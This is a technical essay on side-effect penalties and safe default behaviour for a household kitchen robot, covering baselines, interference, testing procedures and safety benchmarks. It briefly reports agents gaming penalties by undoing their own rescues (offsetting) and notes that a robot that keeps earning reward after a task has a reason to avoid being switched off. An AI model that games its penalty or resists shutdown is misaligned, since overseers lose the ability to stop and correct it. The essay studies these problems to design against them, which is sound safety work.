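If a penalty measures the wrong thing, no choice of weight will fix it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of its waste. The controller may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. By a similar measure, a robot that moves six kitchen chairs causes a bigger change than one that leaves a gas tap slightly open.

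One remedy is to penalise harm instead of change. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the familiar form of utility, an action's outcome minus a weighted penalty, but the penalty is the rate of harm compared with a reference action. This avoids the mistake in the chemical plant example. However, it requires someone to define harm, which a general penalty was meant to avoid.

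*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method preserve the agent's own options rather than other people's. If the kitchen robot clears the counter by putting someone's glasses on a high shelf, its penalty is close to zero because it can still reach them easily, even though their owner can't reach them at all.

Research on robot planning has begun to take others' abilities into account. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) started with a single robot that moves blocks between coloured regions. If the robot puts a block in a region that its next task needs, it has to move the block again later, so it adds the expected cost of the next task to the cost of the present one. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (2024) extends the idea to tasks such as loading a cabinet, where each object's exact position matters.

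Talukder, Phillips and Stein (2026), in *Courteous Anticipation*, add up the expected costs for every robot that shares the space:

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s'} \Big[\, \text{cost of reaching } s' \;+\; \sum_{r} \big(\text{expected cost of robot } r\text{'s next task from } s'\big) \Big]$$

The minimum is over all end states $s'$ that complete the current task. A separate neural network for each robot estimates its expected cost, which made planning about seven times faster than calculating the costs exactly.

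In simulated homes with two robots, this reduced the total cost by 10.4% compared with planning one task at a time, and by 4.5% compared with planning only for the acting robot's own future. In a simulated restaurant with a cook, a server and a cleaner, the savings were 20.5% and 6.7%. Only the cleaner could wash dishes, so a dirty bowl left on the counter held up the other two. The planner had the cleaner wash the bowl before putting it down. The robots that benefited all had known duties, and a family's next request is much harder to predict. But the same sum could also include people, such as someone who can't reach the top shelf.

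Talukder and colleagues also tested a robot with no task. After every two tasks by the cook and the server, the idle cleaner had 100 seconds to prepare the room for whatever might come next. The average time per task fell from 507 to 263 seconds. But such preparation conflicts with a default of holding still. An impact penalty measured against a pause keeps an idle robot still, while a reward for making future tasks easier leads it to do chores such as washing the dishes. In a home, this preparation belongs in the separate helping state that the owner switches on.

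Tests on physical robots are scarce. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* includes a demonstration on a real wheeled robot with an arm, but Talukder and colleagues leave such tests to future work. There seems to be no published trial of relative reachability, attainable utility preservation or the future-task method on a physical robot in a home. A manufacturer using these penalties would probably be the first to test how they behave when the robot has to estimate from a blurred camera image whether a vase is still intact.

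### Asking people, or reading the room

A robot can also learn the penalty from people, who know which side effects matter to them. Lindner and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Sandhya Saisubramanian, Ece Kamar and Shlomo Zilberstein that learns a separate penalty for side effects and reduces it while staying close to the best plan for the task. The designer sets the slack, which is how much task performance the robot may give up. If the slack is 10% and every route that spares the vase takes 15% longer, the robot will break the vase. Hazards such as hot water are better handled in the reverse order, as in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, where the agent first rules out unacceptable actions and then pursues its objective among those that remain.

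*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) covers how a robot can ask people for feedback. A person can approve or reject an action, correct it, choose the safer of two actions, demonstrate a safe one, or look at something while the robot tracks their gaze. The robot groups similar situations and asks more questions in the groups where earlier answers most often contradicted its predictions. It chooses the type of question by weighing how much it expects to learn, how likely the person is to answer and how much effort an answer takes.

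In the vase test, breaking a vase on a carpet was a mild side effect with a penalty of 5, and breaking one on a hard floor was a severe one with a penalty of 10. The robot learned to predict severity from two features, the presence of a vase and the presence of a carpet, so it needed only a few answers to make predictions for the whole room. It learned fastest from corrections, but these required someone to watch it constantly.

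In four simulated settings, the method matched or beat the alternatives at avoiding side effects. Anand and Saisubramanian describe the effect on the task as small, but in the vase test the average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 to 63. An agent that knew the true penalties averaged 54, so the robot was more careful than necessary. The feedback was also simulated, and every answer was assumed to be immediate and correct, which will not hold in a busy household.

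Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a robot could learn what people want without asking them, by looking at how they left the room. As Lindner and colleagues explain, the method assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A vase still intact in a busy hallway is evidence that people have been taking care to walk round it.

Bayes' rule shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose the robot starts out with a 50% belief that the family cares about the vase. If they do, it would survive a month in the hallway with probability 0.95, and if they don't, with probability 0.2. Then

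$$P(\text{they care} \mid \text{intact}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.83$$

The robot has learned this before its first task, without burdening anyone. But a vase on a high shelf would have survived whether or not people cared about it, so the robot learns almost nothing from finding it intact. The robot also cannot easily distinguish care from neglect, and might conclude that the family wants to keep last night's dirty plates on the table. Krakovna and colleagues add that because the method uses the starting state for comparison, they expect the robot to resist changes that people make.

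The two approaches fail in different cases, so they are easy to combine. The robot can use the state of the room to make a first guess about everything in it, then ask only about objects for which that state gives little evidence, such as the vase on the shelf or a jug that someone put down five minutes ago. Both approaches depend on what the robot records, so it cannot learn from either to treat hot jugs differently if it does not record temperature.

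### Using a penalty in the kitchen

Imitation training uses no reward, so the maker has to add the penalty during later reinforcement learning or have the planner use it to choose among several plans. Starting with the planner is easier, because the maker can change the penalty's weight without retraining the policy and can read the plans' scores afterwards.

Suppose the robot has to set down the jug and can reach two clear surfaces. The nearer one takes 2 seconds, but it is where someone usually chops vegetables, and there is a 50% chance that they will soon need the space. The one by the sink takes 4 seconds, with a 10% chance. If moving the jug again would take 20 seconds, the expected totals are

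$$2 + 0.5 \times 20 = 12 \text{ seconds} \qquad\qquad 4 + 0.1 \times 20 = 6 \text{ seconds}$$

so the robot should use the space by the sink. Before it compares them, it has to discard any surface that is hot, close to an edge or within a toddler's reach. Those are fixed limits, and no saving in time should be able to outweigh them.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest using a high penalty as a signal to ask someone, which needs less precision. If every plan for delivering the mug incurs a high penalty because the vase is in the way, the robot can stop and say so. The person may move the vase, tell the robot to go round, or explain that it is plastic.

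## Choosing what counts as doing nothing

An impact penalty measures change against a baseline, which in the examples so far was a robot that pauses. But a robot holding a jug of hot water can pause by continuing to hold it, setting it down or cutting its motors, and each leaves the kitchen in a different state. Whichever one the maker chooses as "no action" becomes the baseline for penalising everything else the robot does. Because this baseline is also the robot's default behaviour, a mistake in choosing the default makes the penalty wrong too.

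Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues treat it as a description of what happens by default, not as a safe course of action. If a vase would have fallen anyway, the robot did not cause the fall and should not be penalised for it. They assume the baseline is given and leave the choice of baseline to later work. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy, one that harms neither the surroundings nor the system itself. The two requirements conflict in a moving car but can coincide in a kitchen, where the maker decides what the robot does by default and can make that behaviour safe.

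### Three baselines

Most impact penalties use one of three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the kitchen as it was when the robot began.
- **Inaction from the start:** the kitchen as it would be now if the robot had done nothing since it began.
- **Inaction from the previous step** (usually called stepwise inaction): the kitchen as it would be now if the robot had done nothing in place of its last action.

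Inaction from the start can mean that the agent is absent or that it is present but passive. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) uses a world in which nobody ever turned the system on as its comparison. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, similarly use the value of a world without the agent as the line between beneficial and detrimental performance. Other work compares the agent with a passive one. A robot that stands in a doorway all day has no impact compared with a passive robot, but it blocks a door that would be clear in a home without a robot.

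The table shows how each baseline handles three events in the kitchen.

| Baseline | Someone tidies the room while the robot works | The robot catches a falling cup | The robot lets go of the jug |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | It gains by putting things back | It gains nothing by dropping the cup again | It pays for the broken jug |
| **Inaction from the start** | It leaves the person alone | It may gain by dropping the cup again | It pays for the broken jug |
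| **Inaction from the previous step** | It leaves the person alone | It gains nothing by dropping the cup again | It may pay almost nothing |

**Interference** means acting to prevent changes that the robot did not cause. If the baseline is the starting state, every plate that someone clears from the table adds to the robot's penalty, so the robot gains by putting the plates back. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it took the dish off the belt. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish off when the baseline was the starting state, but left it on the belt with either inaction baseline.

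The future-task method, which rewards a robot for keeping later tasks possible, has the same weakness if it lacks a baseline. In the 2020 paper, without a baseline, the exact version interfered with the sushi in every run, and the neural-network version did so an average of 0.64 times per run. With an inaction baseline, the exact version did not interfere, and the neural-network version's average fell to 0.05.

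**Offsetting** means undoing one's own work to get back to the baseline. Suppose the robot gets a one-time reward of 10 for catching a cup that is rolling off the counter. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the cup is broken in the baseline because the robot never caught it. With a penalty of 0.5 for each second that the real cup stays whole, the robot loses 30 if it keeps the cup safe for a minute, and ends with −20. If it drops the cup after two seconds, it loses 1 and ends with 9. If the baseline is instead inaction from the previous step, the robot loses 0.5 once for the catch and would lose another 0.5 for dropping the cup, so it does best to leave the cup safe.

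In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues and by Turner and colleagues, agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then offset the rescue by putting the vase back on the belt. Penalties that counted only irreversible losses avoided this problem. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to reduce by putting it back.

The weakness of using inaction from the previous step as the baseline is that it misses **delayed effects**. If the robot makes 50 movements a second, each step lasts 0.02 seconds. The jug falls only about 2 millimetres in the first step after the gripper opens, so a measure that compares positions registers almost no change. One step later, the jug is already falling in the baseline too. When it breaks on the floor 1.1 metres below, about 0.47 seconds after its release, the measure treats the breakage as the default outcome.

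A measure based on later tasks may register the loss of a falling jug immediately if its estimates reflect that nothing can catch it. But it misses damage that the robot could still prevent, such as a sink that will overflow in five minutes because the robot left the tap running.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what happens if the robot takes its action and then does nothing. The penalty compares this with a prediction in which the robot does nothing from the start. A prediction of 24 steps is long enough for the jug, but the sink requires 15,000.

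*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses inaction from the previous step as its baseline, because this baseline penalises each action only once and does not penalise inaction. This is a drawback when a robot has left a tap running, because the robot is not penalised for failing to turn it off.

### Which of its own changes should a robot undo?

With rollouts, the robot receives the penalty for an overflowing sink when it turns on the tap. After that, the overflow is the default outcome, so turning the tap off doesn't reduce the penalty. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Victoria Krakovna's forum name) describes the same problem with a car that accelerates on a straight road while a pedestrian is crossing ahead. The car receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether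 or not it later brakes. Once it is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, and braking may even add to the penalty.

So a robot should sometimes undo its own actions. It is hard to make it turn off the tap without also making it drop the cup. Vika separates effects that are part of the objective, such as an unbroken cup, from effects that were only a means to it, such as a running tap. Vika proposes using inaction from the start as the baseline, which encourages the robot to undo all its effects, and rewarding every state in which the task remains done. The reward for an unbroken cup would then outweigh the gain from dropping it.

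Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward high enough to stop the robot from undoing things it shouldn't may also be high enough to make it ignore side effects of the finished task. Some tasks, such as keeping a room clean, have no finished state. A robot that keeps receiving reward after the task ends has a reason to avoid being switched off, which is a serious drawback in a machine with an emergency stop.

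Vika instead suggests restarting the baseline from the current state whenever the robot earns a task reward. Catching the cup would then make the unbroken cup part of the baseline. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a map of what causes what, so that the robot could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. They have no version for tasks without a distinct goal.

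Whether the robot should undo a change also depends on how long ago it made the change. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again, but that reversing an old change can do severe harm because people may have made decisions based on it. If the robot moved a chair this morning and someone has since put a ladder where the chair was, moving the chair back could be worse than leaving it.

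### When doing nothing is dangerous

Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where a baseline fails completely: an agent is driving a car on a winding road and, at any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't necessarily help because, as Lindner and colleagues note, the car is already moving in the starting state if the agent takes over from a human driver.

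The kitchen robot has the same problem if its maker defines "no action" as motors off and its arm sags without power. Suppose the penalty uses the value of later tasks, which is 0.9 if the jug is full, 0.7 if the robot has spilled water on the floor and 0.2 if the jug has smashed. The table gives the penalty for three outcomes.

| What the robot does | Baseline: hold the jug | Baseline: motors off, counting only losses | Baseline: motors off, counting any change |
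|---|---|---|---|
| **Carries the jug level** | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **Slops water on the floor** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Drops the jug** | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

With the motors-off baseline, a penalty on losses has no effect. A penalty on any change is counterproductive, because it is largest for careful carrying and zero for dropping the jug. Raising that penalty's weight would only strengthen the incentive to drop the jug.

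A less obvious mistake is to define the "no action" baseline as running the vision-language-action (VLA) policy with an empty instruction. Such a policy may turn on the stove, as one did in work by Jang and colleagues, so turning on the stove unprompted could count as no change from the baseline.

The proposed fix is to replace the null action with a policy that is safe whatever the task. For the car, this might mean following the road, although Krakovna and colleagues warn that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts design the baseline, but caution that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. Turner, commenting on Vika's post, suggests training a deliberately "dumber" policy and using it as the inaction baseline.

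The kitchen robot's maker can use the defaults it has already written for each state. While the robot carries the jug, "no action" should mean holding the jug level and then lowering it onto a clear surface, as the table of defaults requires when an instruction disappears. The robot's cameras and the available surfaces still limit how safe this is, but the maker has to solve that problem anyway.

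### What a safe baseline leaves unsolved

Some of Lindner and colleagues' objections apply even with a good default. In surroundings that are sensitive to small disturbances, almost any action leads to a different future. If the robot drives past the cat, the cat goes to another room and knocks something over there instead. The penalty then treats ordinary driving as a large impact. Better prediction makes this worse, because the robot foresees more of these differences.

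Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single predicted futures, an idea from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. For example, the chance that a cat breaks something today may be about the same whether or not the robot drives past. As of 2021, they knew of no working version.

The deviation measure still needs someone to decide which changes are harmful. Rollouts that assume the robot does nothing after its next action can also give the wrong result for a sequence of actions. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can consider jumping but cannot plan its landing. They suggest using the robot's current policy to predict its future instead. For the kitchen robot, that means judging "lift the jug" by what the robot will do next. But the maker should also check what happens if the robot stops halfway, because someone may tell it to.

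These problems limit how much adjusting the weight can help. If driving past the cat and breaking a vase produce similar penalties, a weight high enough to stop the robot from breaking the vase also stops it from driving past the cat, and a lower weight allows both. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing the baseline, the measure and the weight together in settings that increasingly resemble the real one.

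### A penalty with no task

An idle robot has no task reward, which leaves only the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues analysed exactly this case in 2020, because it gives a precise test for interference. They set the task reward to zero and asked whether any policy then earns more than the baseline policy. For the future-task method with a baseline, they proved that none does if actions have predictable results:

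$$W_{\pi}(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

Here $W$ is the total discounted extra reward from the starting state $s_0$, $\pi$ is any policy, and $\pi'$ is the baseline policy. The result holds because the reward for each later task uses the slower of the robot and the baseline, so the robot can at best match the baseline.

So an idle robot does best by following its default. The extra reward favours the default whether it is holding still or reaching for the wine bottle, so the method cannot detect or repair a bad one.

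The proof doesn't extend easily to real homes. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a visitor with a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The robot should not interfere if the visitor was going to knock it over, but should avoid breaking it otherwise. To do this, the robot must know what would have happened on this occasion, and they don't see how to compute that outside a simulation.

Inaction is usually what people want from an idle robot. It doesn't know whether the papers on the table are rubbish or homework, and nobody has asked it to find out. It becomes neglect when the robot caused the problem. Suppose the robot spills water on its way to the table, delivers the jug and goes idle:

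- With inaction from the previous step, the puddle is already part of the baseline. Leaving it costs nothing, and mopping it up may incur a penalty.
- With inaction from before the delivery, the floor is dry in the baseline, so the robot has a reason to mop. It also has a reason to take the jug back to the counter.
- With inaction from the end of the delivery, the puddle is again part of the baseline.

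A maker could easily build the last version by accident, because training usually treats each task as a separate episode with its own start. The maker might not notice that this version removes the robot's responsibility for the previous task.

Measuring harm instead of change still requires the robot's maker to choose a default. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm against a default action and cautions that this need not be "do nothing". A robot that stands beside its own puddle does no harm by standing there if the default is to do nothing, but it does harm if the default is to mop up. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead uses a default level of well-being, which the maker must also choose.

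If someone else spilled the water, an impact penalty gives the robot no reason to act, because the spill is not a side effect of anything the robot did. The robot may still have good reason to tell someone there's water on the floor.

### Rules a maker can use today

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concludes that impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because using them requires observing the state of the surroundings. While the robot is idle, a maker can get much of their benefit from three ordinary rules.

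An idle robot should make only changes that it can undo by itself. A flat ban on irreversible changes is too strict during a task, since cooking may require breaking an egg, but it rules out little that a robot needs to do between tasks. The robot may fold its arms or set down a jug, but it may not pour the water away. Reversible actions can still be dangerous, so the fixed limits around hot surfaces, edges and toddlers also apply.

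With an allowed list, the maker specifies what an idle robot may change, and any other change requires a request. The list can be short: the robot's own posture and position, the object in its gripper, and anything it has switched on, opened, moved or spilled. Lindner and colleagues describe work by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh in which an agent asks a person which other features it may change. The kitchen robot could do the same for anything not on its list.

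The maker can require the robot to undo its own changes before it becomes idle. This means extending the robot's record of what it has switched on or opened to include what it has moved or spilled. The robot has to keep this record after each task ends so that it can go through it before becoming idle.

| Entry in the log | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| **A means to the task**, such as an open door or a running tap | Reverses it |
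| **The requested result**, such as the jug on the table | Leaves it |
| **An accident**, such as a puddle | Warns people, then cleans up if the maker has tested it for that job; otherwise calls for help |
| **Something a person has since moved or used** | Leaves it, or asks |
| **A change more than an hour old** (a placeholder) | Asks |

This duty depends on remembering earlier actions and noticing accidents. In one task in *MIKASA-Robo-MMM* (2026), a robot closes the one open drawer of four, puts an apple on a plate and then has to reopen the same drawer. In scripted runs, it returns 34 to 42 seconds after closing the drawer. All four drawers look closed by then, so a robot that guesses is right one time in four. *LEAF* (2026) includes a box whose lid falls back when the robot opens it and sweeps nearby blocks off their marks. A log of intended actions would contain only "opened the box",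 so the robot has to compare the scene before and after to find the moved blocks.

Putting something back where it was isn't always right either. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), the robot consults a household memory of where things belong, returns misplaced objects there and leaves correctly placed ones alone. This rule is useful if the robot knocks over a pile that was already out of place. But a robot that applied it to the whole room would be tidying without being asked, so an idle robot should use it only for things it has moved itself.

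The robot also needs to deal with the most dangerous entries first. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a set of simulated household tasks, measures damage, including from liquids and heat, rather than change. By that standard, the robot should deal with water near a socket before a chair in the wrong place, even though the chair has moved further.

A stop overrides the robot's duty to clean up, even if the robot is standing beside a puddle it made. The robot should report the puddle in its call for help and leave the cleaning to the person who comes to reset it.

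## Testing the default behaviour

The maker can test the kitchen robot's defaults in five stages: check the written specification, run simulations, cause faults on the real robot, leave it idle for long periods, and monitor it in people's homes. Each stage costs more than the one before, so finding problems early saves money. After any change to the software, the maker has to restart from the first stage, because a retrained policy may behave differently in every state.

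### Checking the specification

In the first stage, which needs no robot, the maker feeds invented sensor readings into the software that tracks the robot's state and checks that it moves to the right row of the table of defaults. If the table has nine rows and there are twelve possible events, there are 108 combinations, and each needs a defined result, even if that result is to stay in the same row. Two events can also coincide, as when the connection drops just as someone takes the jug. Twelve events form 66 pairs, which adds 594 cases across the nine rows. A computer can run all 702 cases in seconds.

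The maker should also set a pass mark for every requirement before seeing any results. For example, testers can't judge whether the robot keeps the jug level until the maker decides how much tilt is too much.

### Paired scenes

A simulator can put every object back in exactly the same place, so the maker can run a scene twice and change only one thing. Jang and colleagues tested policies without a task in this way. Their procedure has four steps:

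1. Load a saved arrangement of objects and let them settle.
2. Check that none of the tasks in the scene is already complete.
3. Run the policy, and check after every step whether it has completed *any* of those tasks, not only the expected one.
4. Reload the arrangement with the same random seeds and run the policy with a different instruction.

Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose an old version of the robot's software moves unasked in 42 of 200 scenes and a new version in 32. If these were two separate groups of scenes, a gap this large would arise by chance about 20% of the time. But suppose both versions moved in the same 30 scenes. Then only the old one moved in 12 scenes, and only the new one in 2. If the versions were equally good, each of those 14 scenes would be a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would be

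$$\frac{2\,(1 + 14 + 91)}{2^{14}} \approx 1.3\%$$

so the new version is very probably better.

A robot with a dead motor would pass any test that only checks whether it stays still, so each scene in which the robot should hold still needs a matching scene in which it should act. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds 51 household tasks around such pairs. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into a harmless slot in the first scene, and the same movement puts the object into a power socket in the second. If the robot completes only the harmless task, it may have recognised the danger. If it completes neither, it lacks the skill to insert the object.

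The tests also record how far the robot gets: an attempt (the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object), a commitment (the robot reaches a nearly irreversible position) or completion. For the jug, commitment might mean tilting it until water reaches the lip. With these measures, a robot that pours hot water but misses the cup would no longer count as safe.

The two test cases in a pair should be hard to tell apart. When Chen and colleagues trained policies on examples of refusal, the policies relied on superficial cues if the safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike. For an idle robot, a good pair is the instruction "put the kettle on" and the statement "I put the kettle on".

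### Takeover tests

A test that always begins at the start of a task misses every state the robot reaches only partway through. In a takeover test, one policy begins the task, the simulator saves the state at chosen moments, and the policy under test takes control from each saved state. Every version of the software starts from the same saved states, so these results are paired too.

Liu and colleagues used this method on policies trained to abandon a forbidden task. They recorded whether the policy completed the task, whether anything fell, and whether the commands reached the limits of what the controller accepts. The last two measures revealed a problem with one type of training, which pushed the policy away from demonstrations of the forbidden task. This training cut completions after takeover from 99.7% to 12.2%, but the policy's commands hit the controller's limits in every episode,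 and physical incidents rose from 12.1% to 16.3%.

For the kitchen robot, the maker mostly needs to test what happens when a default takes over from the policy. Suppose the policy carries the jug for 20 seconds and the simulator saves the state every half second. From each of those 40 states, the maker can trigger a spoken "stop", a lost connection, a camera failure or a low battery, which makes 160 runs. Each saved state has to include any queued movements, or the maker can't tell whether the robot carries them out after the stop.

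A test can also reach the same point twice by repeating the same opening movements. According to *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) was the first benchmark to compare runs with and without a single change made after an identical opening. *CALVIN-MAX* adds that the comparison is most informative when a policy usually succeeds without the change, because a policy that already fails can't show a drop in success.

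### What to vary and record in each state

The table lists the main tests for each row of the defaults. In every state, the maker should also photograph the room before and after each test and list whatever has moved. SafeLife, the grid game from research on impact penalties, scores side effects separately from task performance, and a household test should do the same.

| State | Vary | Record |
|---|---|---|
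| **1. Idle, hands empty** | Missing, overheard and impossible instructions; positions of objects | Non-start rate; uninstructed completions |
| **2. Idle, holding the jug** | Fill level; knocks; how someone takes the jug | Drops; greatest tilt; time until it starts to set down |
| **3. Setting down** | Clutter; height of the surface; "stop" at each stage | Drops; spills; distance from the edge |
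| **4. Parking** | Rugs, cables, pets, blocked routes | Contacts; stopping distance; objects moved |
| **5. Parked** | Hours left alone; radio and conversation; charger faults | Uninstructed movements per hour; drift |
| **6. Person in its path** | Height, speed and direction of approach | Stopping time and distance; restarts that came too early |
| **7. Connection lost** | Moment of loss; old commands arriving late | Any new task started; old commands carried out |
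| **8. Low battery** | Age of the battery; weight of the load; distance to the charger | Drops; charge left once parked |
| **9. Calling for help** | Nobody answers; someone resets it without looking | Movement before a reset; whether the message arrived |

A count of failures can hide how bad they were. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which scored 24 policies on existing simulated tasks, gives the example of a 200-newton limit on contact force. Under a pass-or-fail test, a contact of 201 newtons and an impact of 500 newtons each count as one failure. The maker should therefore record the tilt in degrees and the spill in millilitres as well as whether the robot passed.

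### What existing benchmarks cover

A maker could save work by borrowing from the many existing benchmarks for household safety, but most of them measure whether a robot declines an instruction or carries it out safely, rather than how it behaves between tasks.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series tests the models that plan for robots. The second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), covers the severity of injuries, limits specific to a robot's body, and dangers that develop in a video. *ARC* (2026) reports that every leading model at the time broke the limits it was given in at least 30% of cases.

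The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026. As Parada describes it, it measures whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. These are the decisions the kitchen robot's planner has to make before it leaves row 1. The launch announcement gave no ASIMOV-Agentic scores, as Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, points out, because Google DeepMind put them in a separate technical report. Utomo does list two related scores from the company's charts:

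| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini Robotics ER 1.6** | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| **GPT 5.6 Sol** | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| **Gemini Robotics ER 2** | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The two Gemini models came out within months of each other, but a maker who tested its robot with the older one would have learned very little about the newer one. Even 93.0% accuracy means about one error in 14 cases, which is too many for a model that alone decides when the arm stops near a child.

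*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises three older well-known tests of planners. SafeAgentBench has 750 household tasks, and planners rejected only 5% to 10% of the 450 hazardous ones. In AGENTSAFE, even models that recognised hazards well almost never refused. IS-Bench has 161 scenarios with 388 risks, and checks whether the robot takes precautions in the right order. Order also matters when a robot is between assigned tasks, since it should turn off an overflowing tap before it mops the floor. Prompting planners to reason about safety made them safer on IS-Bench, but they completed fewer tasks.

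HazardArena tests VLA policies instead. Its hazard categories come partly from ISO 13482, the standard that applies to the kitchen robot. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four policies on safe demonstrations only. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous counterparts of those tasks. The same happened on a real robot arm. A maker that improves the robot's skills should therefore expect worse safety results unless it also addresses safety.

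A maker can't test a planner's safety by asking it questions, because a planner may judge an instruction to be risky and still carry it out. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested planners and policies in the same 91 hazardous scenes. When asked directly, ten of the twelve planners judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions to be risky, but only two of the twelve refused in more than 70% of episodes when they controlled the robot. In one scene, the instruction is "close the microwave" and a cat is in the way of the door. GPT-6 Astra recognised the danger to the cat and planned to keep clear of it, but still hit the cat with the door.

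The eight policies almost never refused. They caused little harm because they could rarely do the tasks, and fine-tuning three of the policies on them increased the harm they caused. Chang and colleagues could see this because they included 12 harmless scenes for comparison.

Their benchmark cannot test the kitchen robot's defaults. When they left the robot motionless for a full episode in every scene, no harm occurred. Holding still is therefore always safe in the benchmark, but a robot holding a jug over a toddler, or one that has left oil heating on the stove, needs to act. The simulator also doesn't model objects' temperature or contents, so it has no hot water. OopsieVerse, which measures damage from liquids and heat in simulated tasks, is a better starting point for testing the jug case.

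Other benchmarks add more kinds of scenes, hazards and robots. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) generates scenes ranging from static clutter to moving people, and tests eight policies. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) has 66 basic scenarios in 13 categories, including faulty instructions and poor visibility. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) covers 47 robots and judges safety by what physically happens in the simulation. *RedVLA* (2026) is useful for testing side effects. In one of its examples, a robot knocks over a wine bottle while moving a bowl to a plate, which a test that measures only task success would miss.

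Only a few tests involve a robot that is idle or interrupted:

| Test | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | The robot has no task it can carry out | Whether it starts, and what it completes |
| Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2* | One condition removes the instruction | Robustness to corrupted language |
| *LIBERO-MAX* and *CALVIN-MAX* | Something changes partway through | How the change affects the outcome |
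| Liu and colleagues | A retrained policy takes over a forbidden task | Completion, drops, commands at the limit |
| *EmbodiSafety* (2026) | The robot faces a risk | Whether it recovers alone or hands over to a person |

The first and fourth are the most useful because they count holding still as a success. None of the five appears to test a robot that is idle while holding something dangerous, so the maker has to write its own tests for row 2.

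A Chinese standard for simulators takes effect in April 2027, as one of six standards for humanoid robots. RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) reports that manufacturers' figures have been hard to compare because their test methods differed, and that the standards are meant to make tests reproducible and verifiable. A common platform would let a buyer compare two robots' results, but it would not make the simulation accurate for a particular kitchen. The maker still needs to check a sample of simulated runs against the real robot.

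### Causing faults on the real robot

Real tests should begin with a plastic jug of cold, coloured water, which makes spills easy to see and harmless. The maker then causes one fault at a time, at the worst moment for each:

- **Freeze a camera image.** This is harder to detect than a dead camera because pictures keep arriving.
- **Make the gripper sensor read "empty"** while the gripper holds the jug.
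- **Crash the planner**, or delay its next instruction, while the arm is fully stretched out.
- **Send a stray movement command** to an idle arm, slow enough that it takes several seconds to move 1 cm.
- **Cut the power** during a handover, then restore it.

The second test shows whether the robot detects a conflict between two of its sources, since the planner's record should still list the jug. The fourth test checks monitored standstill, which should stop the arm however slowly it moves.

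The measuring equipment also needs testing. Chang and colleagues checked their automatic judge by forcing every dangerous outcome and confirming that it counted each one as harm. The maker can do the same by moving the idle arm 6 cm by hand and confirming that the recording no longer counts as a non-start. Repeating hundreds of such trials is tedious, but *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that automates setting up, running and ending tests on physical robots.

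### Verification and validation in ISO 10218-1

Safety standards distinguish verification from validation, and a robot can pass the first but fail the second. Verification checks whether the robot meets its specification, for example whether it stops within 0.36 seconds with a full jug. Validation checks whether the specification suits the intended use, for example whether 0.36 seconds is fast enough in a kitchen with a toddler.

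The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 has a short, separate clause on verification and validation (ISO, 2025). Annex G, which lists ways to verify and validate the design, runs to about 19 pages and is informative, meaning that it offers guidance. Annex H, on measuring stopping time and stopping distance, is normative, so a maker has to follow it to claim that a robot meets the standard. Another informative annex covers how to build the restart interlock and its reset.

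The separation formula turns the stopping measurements into a pass mark. In the earlier example, a person walked at 1.6 metres a second, the robot drove at 0.5 and took 0.1 seconds to react, and the allowances came to 0.12 metres. If $t_2$ is the braking time, the distance needed is

$$S = 1.6\,(0.1 + t_2) + 0.05 + 0.25\,t_2 + 0.12 = 0.33 + 1.85\,t_2$$

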